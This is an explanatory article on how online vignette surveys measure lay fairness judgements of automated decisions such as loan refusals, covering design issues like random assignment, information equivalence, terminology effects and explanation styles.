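# How online scenario surveys measure lay judgements of automated decisions

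## What these surveys ask and how one is run

An online scenario survey is an experiment in the form of a questionnaire. Researchers recruit people over the internet and show them a short invented case in which a computer system decides something about a person, such as a bank's software turning down a loan application. The respondents then rate the decision on questions such as whether it was fair and whether the applicant deserved it. Different respondents usually read slightly different versions of the case, and the researchers compare their answers. The aim is to learn what ordinary people think of automated decisions, which may differ greatly from what lawyers or engineers think.

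An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person wholly or mainly by itself. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a narrower group, giving people special rights over decisions that are solely automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In the UK's amended version, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), solely automated means that there is "no meaningful human involvement". The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a payment system that rejects certain cards does not make a decision, because it only applies a rule that a human set in advance. The ICO counts a video service's recommendations as decisions, but ones that seldom have a significant effect. It considers an automatic refusal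 of credit significant, and says an automatic freeze on a bank account can be.

Survey researchers have good reason to use the looser definition, because a strict one would leave out most of the automated decision-making people encounter. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) puts fully autonomous systems at only 2% of the uses of automated decision-making in UK finance.

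### Why anyone wants lay opinions on this

Interest in these surveys is partly legal. Under the GDPR (official text on EUR-Lex), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, in "clear and plain language". The EU's highest court considered what counts as meaningful after an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month following an automated credit check. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and providing the algorithm alone is not enough. Whether a given explanation meets that standard depends partly on how lay people understand it, so researchers need to ask them.

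Regulators also want to know what the public will accept. Since 5 February 2026, organisations in the UK may make solely automated decisions on far wider grounds than before, provided that they inform the person, hear objections, offer human intervention and let the person contest the result. To justify new guidance on these rules, the ICO cited a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. In *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?*, however, the ICO cited "important evidence" that people see automated processes as potentially fairer than human ones. This evidence came from a scenario experiment and some focus groups that it had commissioned. The focus groups are odd evidence for that view, because all 33 job seekers who took part reacted strongly against fully automated hiring. Revealing Reality,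 which ran the groups, reported in *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) that only some had at first expected automation to be fairer.

Scenario surveys are used to find out whether a change to a decision, such as a different explanation or a human in place of the machine, would change what people think of it. Polls are not much help with this because they measure general attitudes. Nor are two-hour group discussions, which bring out people's reasons but involve only a few participants, who hear one another talk.

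All three methods measure perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a decision or process is, rather than whether it is in fact fair. Computer scientists test systems against formal criteria such as demographic parity, which roughly means that different groups get good outcomes at the same rate. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can pass such a test and still strike the people it affects as unjust. A system can also fail the test and seem fair, perhaps because its explanation is well phrased. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, still want designers to understand when and why citizens find these systems unfair, because citizens live with the decisions. That seems right, as long as high ratings aren't treated as a substitute for testing the system itself.

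### The parts of the experiment

The invented case is called a scenario, or vignette. A feature that the researchers vary is a factor, and the version of the scenario that a respondent sees is their condition. The experiment that the ICO cited, *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human* (2023), has about the simplest useful design. Respondents judged a hiring decision. One factor was whether an AI system or a human made the decision, and the other was whether it went for or against the candidate. Two factors with two values each make four conditions, which is usually called a 2 × 2 design. A factor can also have more than two values. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) used four degrees of human and machine involvement in scenarios about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees.

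A trustworthy comparison requires assigning respondents to conditions at random. If the researchers ran one condition on weekday mornings and the other late at night, the two groups might differ in age or occupation, and those differences could explain a gap in their ratings just as well as the scenario could. When the survey software assigns each respondent at random, such differences even out on average.

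Let Y<sub>i</sub>(1) be the rating that respondent *i* would give to a decision that comes with an explanation, and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) the rating that the same person would give without one. The effect of the explanation on that person is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because a person can read a case for the first time only once. But if respondents are assigned to the two versions at random, the average rating in one group minus the average in the other is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. The estimate can still be off by chance. With 65 people in each group, and ratings that typically differ from the average by about a point, chance alone will often make the two group averages differ by a tenth or two of a point.

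Showing each respondent only one condition is called a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, each respondent sees several conditions, and the researchers compare each person's answers across them. This removes stable differences between people from the comparison, but it lets respondents see what changes from one version to the next.

The ratings come from Likert items. A Likert item is one statement with an ordered set of answers, for instance from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Several items on one concept, combined into a score, make a Likert scale. (Researchers often say "Likert scale" when they only mean the answer options of a single item.)

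### Four kinds of justice

The statements that respondents rate come mostly from older research on human decisions, such as those of courts and employers. Psychologists in that field found early on that people can think a decision fair even when it goes against them. Later work, much of it by the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt, split judgements of fairness into four parts, which a refused loan can illustrate.

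Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome, such as whether this applicant, with this income and these debts, deserved a refusal. Procedural justice is the fairness of the process, including the logic of the decision and the factors that went into it. Informational justice concerns the explanation, which should be candid, thorough and suited to the person who gets it. Interactional justice concerns whether the bank treated the applicant with dignity and respect.

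In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) summarise findings that, in human settings, a thorough explanation helps people judge whether the procedure was just, and people who think the procedure was just are more likely to accept the outcome as just. These links are much of the reason to hope that a legal right to an explanation helps people.

The boundaries between the listed categories are not settled. Lindermayr and colleagues put explanations under interactional justice, together with respectful treatment. Starke and colleagues, adapting the scheme to algorithms, describe "interpersonal" fairness as leaving protected data alone and respecting privacy, which is very different from courtesy. So two surveys that use the same label for a rating may have measured different things.

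### One study from start to finish

Binns and colleagues, a group from Oxford and University College London, wanted to know whether those links also hold when a machine decides, and whether the style of the explanation changes how just the decision seems. They chose five contexts:

- applying for a personal loan
- applying for a promotion at work
- car insurance priced from personal details and a sensor that records how the customer drives
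- an airline picking passengers to re-route from an overbooked flight
- a bank freezing an account on suspicion of money laundering

Each scenario had to describe a decision that many people face, with real consequences, where a company might plausibly use machine learning and the GDPR might apply. In judging whether the GDPR might apply, the researchers deliberately read "solely automated" more loosely than lawyers do. The scenarios remain relevant, since credit, insurance, promotion and access to a bank account all appear in the ICO's 2026 list of areas where a decision may be significant.

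Every case ended badly for the person in it. This was a sensible choice, because people mostly ask for explanations after bad news, and earlier research had found that they also care more about procedure then. But it means the study didn't measure how people judge an approved loan.

One scenario describes Sarah, a 35-year-old customer of the car insurer who has been driving for 17 years and has had one accident, which was not her fault. She drives about 800 miles a month, a fifth of it at night, and breaks the speed limit roughly once every two months. The computer system, which uses data on thousands of other drivers to predict how likely she is to make a claim, has not given her the cheapest premium. The scenario then gives the insurer's explanation, which the researchers varied. One version describes a similar past customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year. Other versions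 describe which inputs counted for and against the customer, what would have had to be different for a better result, or how the system treats people in the same demographic groups. A control condition had no explanation. In early trials people tended to skip the explanations, so the researchers put them in dialog boxes.

The explanation addresses Sarah as "you", but the respondent is not Sarah. Respondents are reading someone else's letter and rating five statements about it, on a 5-point range from strong agreement to strong disagreement:

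| Statement | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|
| "I agree with the decision" | Plain agreement |
| "I understand the process by which the decision was made" | Informational justice |
| "The factors considered in the decision were appropriate" | Procedural justice |
| "The decision-making process was fair" | Procedural justice |
| "The individual deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour" | Distributive justice |

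The researchers asked outright, and first, whether people agreed, because pretest respondents had treated the justice statements as a roundabout way of asking this. They left out interactional justice because pretest respondents could not make sense of questions such as whether they had been able to express their views. This was partly because the case was hypothetical and partly because the other party was a computer. The omission is a bit of a loss, given that a chance to make representations is now one of the safeguards in UK law.

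Binns and colleagues began with a lab study of 19 people, recruited through social media and through flyers in places like cafés, churches and libraries in a small UK city. Each participant thought aloud while rating 15 cases, three per context, which took 34 minutes on average. Three researchers independently coded the transcripts for themes. Nearly everyone found the airline cases very unfair. With ratings that low, the effect of an explanation would not show, so the team left the airline context out of the online study.

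The online phases recruited only UK adults, through Prolific, a platform where people sign up to take part in research. In the between-subjects study, 325 respondents were split at random into five groups of 65, one for each explanation style and one for the control. Each group saw 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation. Respondents rated five statements per case, or 60 in total, which took seven and a half minutes on average, including reading time.

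The within-subjects study had 65 respondents and covered only the loan and insurance contexts. In it, four different lenders or insurers turned down the same person, each with a different style of explanation, in random order. The researchers added this phase because people in the lab, who had seen several styles, seemed to be comparing them. The two designs produced different results.

### Three things one might want to know

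Researchers could use a survey like this to study what people say about a described case, what causes them to say it, or what they would do if the decision were real. The evidence is strongest for the first question and weakest for the last.

These surveys record what people say, so the doubt is mostly about which people were asked. Binns and colleagues surveyed almost twice as many women as men online, all of them in the UK, and do not present the samples as representative. The wording also limits what the answers show, because "I understand the process" measures whether respondents felt they understood. The researchers did not set out to test whether respondents had the system's logic right.

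Causal conclusions from these surveys depend on random assignment. If the group that read about Claire had given lower ratings than the group that read about Sarah's inputs, the cause would have to be either chance or the explanation. But it would be unclear which part of the explanation was responsible, because the styles also differed in length and format, despite efforts to standardise them. Binns and colleagues concede that this may have been a confounding factor, a second difference that could produce the result by itself. Even without this problem, the result would be about reading a described refusal, which is not quite the same as receiving one.

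The survey provides no direct evidence of what people would do. Nobody in it lost a loan or paid a higher premium, and nobody could appeal or ask for a human to review the decision. People who rate a refusal as unfair may be more likely to complain or change insurers, but finding out would take a different kind of study. Binns and colleagues cite a reason for caution from research on news recommendations. Users said they wanted explanations for the stories they were shown, but when they got them, they opened no more stories than before.

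## Writing the scenario

Most scenarios are only a few sentences long. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018), which reports an experiment on decisions at work, describes a call centre where an algorithm evaluates employees by the content and tone of their calls. The algorithm has evaluated a worker called Jayln from past recordings. Respondents rated how fair this was for Jayln without learning whether the evaluation was good or bad, what depended on it, how often the algorithm made mistakes or whether anyone would listen to a complaint. Respondents fill such gaps with their own assumptions. If those assumptions differ between two conditions, the researcher has varied more than the one feature that differs in the text.

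| Part of the scenario | What researchers can learn by varying it | What may change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Whether opinions depend on the kind of decision | Stakes, familiarity, who readers think is affected |
| Decision-maker | Whether people mind a machine deciding | Assumed accuracy, cost and chance of appeal |
| Person affected | Whether people judge alike for different applicants | Assumed income, work history or family |
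| Inputs | Which data people accept as grounds for a decision | Assumed accuracy, a sense of being watched |
| Outcome | Whether a good result makes the process seem fairer | Whether the decision looks correct |
| Stakes | Whether people demand more when more is at risk | Who the applicant seems to be (a larger loan suggests a richer one) |
| Perspective (respondent or someone else) | Whether being affected changes the judgement | Self-interest, sympathy, the wish to give a respectable answer |

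Researchers can easily change several features of a scenario at once. Lee compared the call centre with three other workplaces, including a factory where an algorithm assigns maintenance jobs. Lee classed the factory task as one that needs mechanical skills and the call-centre task as one that needs human skills. But the factory algorithm also uses records of worn-out parts to assign a routine job, while the call-centre algorithm uses recordings of a person's voice to judge someone. The workers' names differ too, so a gap between participants' judgements of the two tasks could have several causes.

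### A manager or an algorithm

Lee's comparison is much cleaner within each task, because the two versions differ in little more than the words "manager" and "algorithm". The 228 respondents were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small paid online jobs. Each read one version of one task, so there were about 28 people per condition. They rated fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

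| Task | Manager decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 |
| Scheduling shifts in a café | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The last two gaps are too large to be chance, unlike the first two. Lee had predicted the reverse for hiring and evaluation, reasoning that people would expect less favouritism from an algorithm. The café scores are low in both versions because respondents objected to the worker getting only a few hours' notice of a shift, whoever had decided it.

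Lee also asked respondents for their reasons, which show how much they had inferred from one word. They assumed the manager was qualified, since managers get their jobs for a reason. Many assumed the hiring algorithm was a crude sorter that would search for keywords and miss a good personality. Some thought it would treat everyone alike, or get through more applications than a human could read in time. So at least some respondents were comparing an experienced manager with a keyword filter, although the scenario mentions neither.

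*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) formally defines this problem. Let Z be the version a respondent reads, 1 for the algorithm and 0 for the manager, and let B<sub>i</sub>(Z) be what respondent *i* then believes about the background of the story. The two versions are information equivalent if B<sub>i</sub>(1) = B<sub>i</sub>(0) for every respondent. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because respondents form these beliefs only after assignment, when they read the scenario.

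Suppose readers of the algorithm version think an appeal is 40 percentage points less likely to succeed than readers of the manager version do, and each 10-percentage-point drop in that likelihood lowers the fairness rating by 0.2 points. Beliefs about appeals would then account for 0.8 points of the gap in fairness ratings between the two versions. A company could remove that part of the gap by offering a proper appeal, and it would be wrong to attribute it to a dislike of machines.

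Whether a scenario should hold a belief constant depends on the research question. A bank that plans to replace its loan officers with software wants to know how customers would react, including whether they would expect more mistakes. That same expectation is a confound for a researcher who asks whether people object to a machine even when it decides just as well as a person.

### Keeping the background constant

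Dafoe and colleagues tested several remedies on 3,080 Americans. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, which the text called either a democracy or not a democracy, and said whether they would support attacking it. They also answered placebo questions about background facts that the varied feature could not have caused, such as the country's religion, wealth and oil reserves ten years earlier. A difference between the two groups' answers would show that the wording had changed their assumptions. In the basic version, the groups differed on every one of these facts. Respondents told that the country was a democracy imagined it as richer, whiter and more Christian, which is a sensible guess based on the real world.

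Asking respondents to treat the case as general did not help. Stating facts about the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced differences in what respondents assumed about those points and closely related ones, but large differences remained on religion and wealth. Adding a chance event to the story worked best. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president survives and the country stays democratic, or the president dies and the army takes power. Most of the differences shrank substantially, because respondents have less reason to picture two different kinds of country when chance determines the outcome.

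People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version. So a failure of information equivalence does not always overturn a result, but researchers have to check to know whether it does.

These remedies carry over to automated decisions, at some cost:

- **Stating the facts.** The text could say that the manager and the algorithm make equally many mistakes, and that the applicant can appeal in both cases. Long texts tire respondents, however, and some combinations are hard to believe. Few people have met a manager with a published error rate.
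- **Crossing factors.** Researchers can vary the stated accuracy separately from the decision-maker, which also shows how much accuracy matters. This multiplies the conditions. With two levels of accuracy, Lee's groups of 28 would have shrunk to 14.
- **Adding a chance event.** A bank with a backlog could draw lots to decide which applications go to a loan officer and which to its software. Readers would then picture the same bank in both versions, but they could still think the software less accurate. They might also resent the lottery.
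- **Asking placebo questions.** In a loan scenario, researchers could ask how large the bank was before it bought the software. This detects a problem without curing it, and lengthens the survey.

Even a well-made chance event can leave groups of respondents picturing different scenarios. In another experiment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, a firm gave out free childcare places by lottery, and respondents learned whether they had won one. The two groups still pictured somewhat different firms, possibly because winners assumed there were many places and losers assumed there were few.

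Adding facts can also strengthen unwanted inferences. If the nuclear scenario is set in the Middle East, readers can infer even more about the country's likely religion from the word "democracy" than they can when the location is unspecified.

Lee's experiment has a more ordinary flaw of this kind, because it gave a definition to the algorithm group but nothing comparable to the manager group. The definition described algorithms as rules that a computer follows, and this one as deciding "autonomously without human intervention". Lee included it so that everyone would have the same thing in mind, but concedes that it may have made algorithms sound neutral.

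### What to call the system

Researchers have called these systems algorithms, robots, computers and other names, often without giving a reason. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether the name matters. In their first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms without any scenario. "Artificial intelligence" scored higher for complexity than "automated system" (3.76 against 3.19 on a 5-point scale) and higher for capability than "sophisticated statistical model" (4.01 against 3.44).

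The second experiment used Lee's factory and call-centre scenarios, with the worker now called Chris in both. The 622 respondents each read one scenario with one of six terms or "a manager", about 45 people per condition. In the call centre, the average fairness ratings on the 7-point scale were:

| Who evaluates Chris | Fairness |
|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 |
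| Algorithm | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 3.41 |
| Robot | 3.38 |
| Computer program | 3.15 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 |

The choice of term can therefore change ratings by up to one point, which is a lot for a detail that many researchers never explain. Respondents still rated the manager well above the automated system, whichever term described it. The statistical model was rated highest of the ten terms here, although respondents in the first experiment had rated it the least capable, so people don't simply prefer the system that sounds most capable. The word "sophisticated" may have helped, as none of the other terms included a favourable adjective.

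In the factory scenario, average fairness ratings hardly differed between terms, ranging from 5.56 to 5.91. Lee had found no significant difference in trust between the manager and the algorithm. Langer and colleagues found none between the manager and "computer program" or "robot", but the other four terms received significantly lower trust ratings than the manager. They conclude that the choice of term could decide whether a repeat of Lee's study succeeds. However, wording cannot be the whole reason Lee's result did not hold up, because one of the four less trusted terms was "algorithm", the word Lee used. The two experiments also differed in country and year.

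Langer and colleagues recommend choosing the term for the system deliberately and reporting it. They suspect that the term matters most when respondents know nothing else about the system, and that stating the system's accuracy, such as 95%, would weaken the effect. They did not test this.

### Good news and bad news

People tend to find a decision fairer when it goes their way, an effect called outcome favourability. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) compared this effect with that of learning that a system is biased. They told 579 MTurk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates, submitted a worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers had invented the algorithm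 and chosen the results at random, as they explained afterwards.

In the unbiased version of the table, every group had an error rate between 6.2% and 6.5%. In the biased version, the rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and ranged from 0.7% for white people to 14.1% for the "other" racial category. Failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on a 7-point scale, and the biased table lowered it by 0.40 points. Failing had an effect even on people who had expected to fail, so surprise at a wrong answer does not fully explain it.

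This is good evidence that people mark a system down for rejecting them, but weaker evidence that they care more about their own result than about bias, because the researchers chose how large to make each contrast. Pass and fail are as different as results can be, but the error rates could have differed more. The biased table also meant different things to different readers. It showed a white man that the biased algorithm was more accurate for people like him than the unbiased one.

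Wang and colleagues varied four more features, including who had built the algorithm and how much the organisation published about it, which made 96 combinations with about six people in each. Groups this small can work because the researchers do not compare them one by one. To estimate the effect of failing, they compared everyone who failed with everyone who passed, nearly 290 people on each side. None of the four features changed the ratings by itself, but the biased table lowered them more when an outside company had built the algorithm. That finding rests on fewer people and comes from one of ten such combinations that Wang and colleagues tested, so it needs repeating.

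The outcome also affects how people compare machines with humans. In the six experiments of *For me or against me?*, 2,794 participants judged decisions by an AI system or a human that went for or against them. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026), participants imagined, for example, that a colleague had taken credit for their work or that they had caused an accident, with a bonus or promotion at stake. They considered favourable decisions fair from either source, but found unfavourable ones fairer when they came from the AI.

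The eleven studies in *Thumbs Up or Down* appear to contradict this, but in both sets of results the outcome matters less when a machine decides. Consumers in those studies reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, and the difference was smaller for rejections. Miazek and Bocian (2025) found the same pattern in *When AI is fairer than humans*, which reports three experiments on financial decisions with 1,880 Americans. Self-interest affected people's judgements of both human and AI decision-makers, but less so for AI.

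If that pattern is general, a comparison that uses only refusals will make machines look better than one that uses only approvals would. Researchers can avoid this by pairing each outcome with each type of decision-maker, as in the hiring experiment the ICO cited. Lee's hiring scenario stops before the result, so respondents had to guess how the applicant had fared.

These experiments also differ in perspective. Wang and colleagues' respondents believed that the algorithm had judged them, while those in *For me or against me?* imagined being judged. Lee wrote about other people because respondents are then less likely to give the answer that makes them look good. But such a scenario leaves out most of the self-interest that people bring to decisions about themselves.

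### How much background to give

Some researchers worry that respondents know too little about the setting to judge a system in it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested whether giving respondents more information changes their judgements. Their two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail, had 1,193 respondents in total. The scenario's algorithm either favoured historically marginalised groups (affirmative), favoured historically privileged ones (discriminatory) or treated everyone equally (fair). A control version did not say how the algorithm treated different groups. The scenarios did not use the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory", which might have influenced respondents' answers.

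The second factor was context. One group read two paragraphs on past and present discrimination in hiring or bail, then rated how fair such decisions are in their country. Another group gave the rating without reading the paragraphs, and a third did neither. The rating-only group is useful because it lets researchers separate the effect of the information from the effect of being prompted to think about the subject.

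The type of algorithm accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and a quarter for bail. The context had no detectable effect in either experiment. Lima and colleagues had planned for enough respondents to detect a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. In the hiring experiment, they recruited two groups, saw that the rating alone made no difference, and a week later recruited the group that read the paragraphs. This meant respondents were not randomly assigned between that group and the other two. The bail experiment did not have this problem and gave the same result, which makes the finding more believable. Still, two impersonal paragraphs are a weak way to change people's views about injustice.

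The scenarios did not name the marginalised groups, so Lima and colleagues asked respondents which groups came to mind. Over 80% mentioned racial minorities. Although the wording was the same, people who had read about bail were more likely to mention race and poverty, while people who had read about hiring were more likely to mention gender and sexual orientation. This makes it harder to explain why respondents preferred the affirmative algorithm to the discriminatory one in hiring but rated the two about equally in bail. The difference could come from the setting or from the groups that people pictured. Naming the groups would settle that, but Lima and colleagues feared that people would reject information that cast them as privileged.

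### Trying the scenario out

A pretest can show whether readers see the scenario as the researcher does. Lee asked 21 people whether algorithms or managers would do each task better, on a scale from 1 (algorithms) to 3 (managers). The factory task scored 1.4 and the call centre task 2.9, which supports Lee's division into mechanical and human tasks. These scores also make part of the main result less surprising, because if people think managers are better at evaluating staff, they will naturally trust a manager's evaluation more.

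During the survey, researchers can use a manipulation check, which tests whether respondents noticed the varied feature as intended. An attention check only tests whether they are reading. All of Lee's respondents correctly answered whether a human or an algorithm had decided. The small gaps in the factory and café scenarios therefore did not come from people overlooking who had decided, but respondents may still have pictured decision-makers who were not equally competent.

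Checking whether respondents have understood or remembered the scenario can affect the results. Wang and colleagues made respondents pass a quiz on the algorithm before continuing, so everyone had taken in the error rates, probably far more thoroughly than an ordinary applicant would. Langer and colleagues excluded 24 people who could not recall which term they had read. This seems reasonable, but "robot" is easier to remember than "sophisticated statistical model". When a check is harder to pass in one condition than in another, excluding those who fail can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

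Pretests also identify scenarios that nearly everyone condemns, like the overbooked flight that Binns and colleagues dropped. If a good explanation moves a passenger's opinion from "outrageous" to "merely very unfair", a 5-point item records both opinions as "strongly disagree", and the explanation appears to have had no effect. Dropping the scenario avoids this floor effect, but the results then cover only decisions on which people don't already agree, so an airline can't use them to learn whether explanations calm its passengers. Binns and colleagues could have kept overbooking in the study by using a milder version of the case or a scale with more points at the negative end.

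The same thing can happen at the top of a scale. The terms barely affected fairness ratings in the factory, and Langer and colleagues suggest this is because people expect machines to do such work and so pay little attention to what the machines are called. But the manager scored only 5.96 there, and every term scored within half a point of that, so there may have been no room for a better name to help. The answers also varied less between people than in the call centre, as one would expect if many people were near the top of the scale.

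### Why one scenario is not enough

Lee's four tasks show why a single scenario can't support a conclusion about managerial decisions in general. A researcher who used only the factory task would have found that people consider algorithms about as fair as managers, while one who used only the call centre task would have found a gap of 2.72 points.

More respondents would only have made the estimate for that one scenario more precise. A general claim depends on how much the gap varies between scenarios. Lee's four gaps average 1.24 points. If the four tasks were a random draw from all managerial decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about −0.6 to 3.1. Because that interval includes zero, four scenarios could not establish that managers score higher on average, although the call-centre result by itself is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is only an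 illustration, since Lee chose the tasks to represent two kinds and did not draw them at random. Lee lists the use of just four decisions as a limitation. Some statistical models treat scenarios as a sample in this way, but they require a study with more than one scenario.

Dafoe and colleagues think such limits may be built into survey experiments. Respondents found their scenario about an unnamed country much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe, even though it seemed general. Respondents who read about "a bank" or "a company" probably imagine a particular kind of bank or company too.

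To support a claim about automated decisions in general, researchers can use several scenarios that differ in ways that might affect people's judgements. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used three from quite different parts of government. Lima and colleagues added a bail scenario to a hiring one because applicants compete for a job and defendants do not compete for bail. They changed as little of the text as possible between the two. A more systematic approach would be to list the decisions that a claim is meant to cover, sort them by stakes, inputs and typical outcome, and draw some from each group. This takes much more work than writing one vignette. A researcher with time for only one can still publish a sound result if the title names the decision studied, such as "call-centre evaluations", rather than "automated decisions".

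## Varying the explanation

Researchers can change only the reasons given for a decision and keep the rest of the scenario the same. The kind of reason given is called the explanation style. Binns and colleagues took their four styles from technical work on explaining machine-learning models and from legal writing on transparency. They kept only styles that work with any kind of model and could plausibly satisfy the GDPR's requirement for meaningful information.

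An invented loan refusal shows how the explanation styles differ. Tomasz, who is 29, asks a bank for a £9,000 loan. He earns £23,000 a year, owes £4,200 on credit cards and missed two payments last year. The bank's software turns him down.

| Style | What it contains | What the bank might write to Tomasz |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each input counted for or against the applicant | "Missed payments counted heavily against you (−5) and existing debt less so (−3). Your income counted slightly in your favour (+1)." |
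| Sensitivity | How far an input would have to change to reverse the decision | "We would have approved the loan if you had asked for £6,500 or less, owed no more than £2,000 or missed no payments." |
| Case-based | The most similar case in the data used to train the system | "A previous customer, Daniel, earned £24,000, owed £3,900 and had missed one payment. Daniel stopped repaying a similar loan after 14 months." |
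| Demographic | Past results for people in the same categories | "Among past customers, 19% of those aged 25 to 34 failed to repay, as did 23% of those earning £20,000 to £25,000." |

All four letters could be true of the same refusal, but Tomasz would learn something different from each. He can tell from the input-influence letter that missed payments mattered most, but not how many would lead to a refusal. He can tell from the sensitivity letter that he could get a loan now by asking for less. The other two letters cite Daniel's default and Tomasz's age, 29, and he can't change either.

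People in the lab study by Binns and colleagues noticed such differences. One approved of a refusal that came with alternatives, such as a smaller loan, but objected to a case-based explanation because one employee's poor performance proves little about another's. Another complained that a statistic about women's frozen bank accounts gave "no information you can do anything with".

### What to compare an explanation with

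The usual control is a group that reads the decision without any explanation. A survey without this group can rank the explanation styles, but it can't show whether any of them is better than no explanation. Binns and colleagues had such a group but seem to have left it out of their main tests of style. Those tests have three degrees of freedom between groups, which is one fewer than the number of groups compared, so they cover four of the five groups. They therefore compare the styles only with one another, and most of them found no significant difference when each respondent saw a single style.

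A no-explanation group has a weakness too. Its members read less text, and the bank in their version may seem ruder. If people who get an explanation give higher ratings, the cause could be the reasons or just the fact that the bank wrote a few polite sentences. Researchers can find out by adding a second control, a text as long as the real explanation but with no information in it. Tomasz's might read: "Our system carefully assessed the details in your application. It compared them with our lending criteria, which apply to all customers. On this occasion, the result did not meet the criteria." Such a text is called a placebic explanation. With all three groups, researchers can split the total effect in two:

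real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

Suppose the average fairness ratings are 2.6 with no explanation, 3.1 with the placebic one and 3.2 with the real one. The real explanation raises ratings by 0.6 points, but 0.5 of that comes from getting any explanation at all and only 0.1 from the real one's content.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found that people were as satisfied with placebic explanations, which have no real content, as with real ones. The researchers asked 189 US residents to work out when people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money. Everyone did ten practice rounds and saw the right answers afterwards. One group also got real explanations, one got placebic ones and one got none. All three groups then did ten more rounds without help. People who had read real explanations made smaller errors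 than those who had read placebic ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Nobody faced a refusal, so the experiment is evidence about satisfaction and learning rather than fairness.

It is less clear whether empty reasons work when they come from a machine. In one of the earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues review, Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. Bingjie Liu found that they raised trust only when people thought a human had provided them. Researchers therefore need their own placebic group, rather than a standard placebo effect from the literature that they subtract from their results.

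### Separating style from everything else

Binns and colleagues wrote all their explanations as plain text so that participants would not be comparing a chart with a paragraph. Format may not matter much, however. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people using an optimisation system, found that trust was higher with explanations than without, but did not differ significantly between visual, rule-based and ordinary-language explanations.

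Content is much harder to keep equal. Tomasz's four letters differ in length and in how many inputs they cover. Only the demographic letter reveals that the bank keeps figures by age, which some readers will think unfair in itself, and only the sensitivity letter offers a way to get a loan. If respondents rated the sensitivity letter highest, the reason could be its style, its useful advice or that it contains nothing objectionable.

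A researcher can separate some of these by varying style and the amount of information independently. For example, the researcher can write two versions each of the input influence and sensitivity explanations, one covering a single input and the other covering four. In the one-input sensitivity letter, Tomasz would read only that he would have got the loan with no missed payments, and in the one-input influence letter, only that missed payments counted heavily against him. Placebic sentences can make the short versions as long as the others. The scenario itself should list all of Tomasz's details in every condition, so that participants learn no new facts about him from the letters.

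Call the four average ratings I<sub>1</sub>, I<sub>4</sub>, S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>4</sub>, where the letter stands for the style and the number for how many inputs the explanation covers. Then:

- effect of style = [(S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>4</sub>) − (I<sub>1</sub> + I<sub>4</sub>)] / 2
- effect of amount = [(I<sub>4</sub> + S<sub>4</sub>) − (I<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>1</sub>)] / 2
- interaction = (S<sub>4</sub> − S<sub>1</sub>) − (I<sub>4</sub> − I<sub>1</sub>)

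The interaction measures whether extra inputs help more in one style than in the other, and it is the hardest of the three effects to estimate. With 65 people per group and ratings that typically differ from the average by a point, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point for style or amount and about half a point for the interaction. Adding a group given a placebic explanation and a group given none brings the total to 390 people.

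This design still leaves out whether the applicant can act on the explanation. A third factor could cover that, with half the letters naming inputs Tomasz can change, such as the size of the loan, and half naming inputs he can't, such as how long he has had a bank account. Age would be a poor choice for the unchangeable input, because readers may object to its use for other reasons.

### More information, higher ratings

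Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied the amount of information in the explanations without crossing it with style. Each condition added information to the one before it. The 397 respondents, recruited through Prolific, read about refused home loans. The explanations came from a model that the researchers had trained on a public dataset of loan decisions. Respondents rated informational justice and trustworthiness on 5-point items and could write down what information they still lacked.

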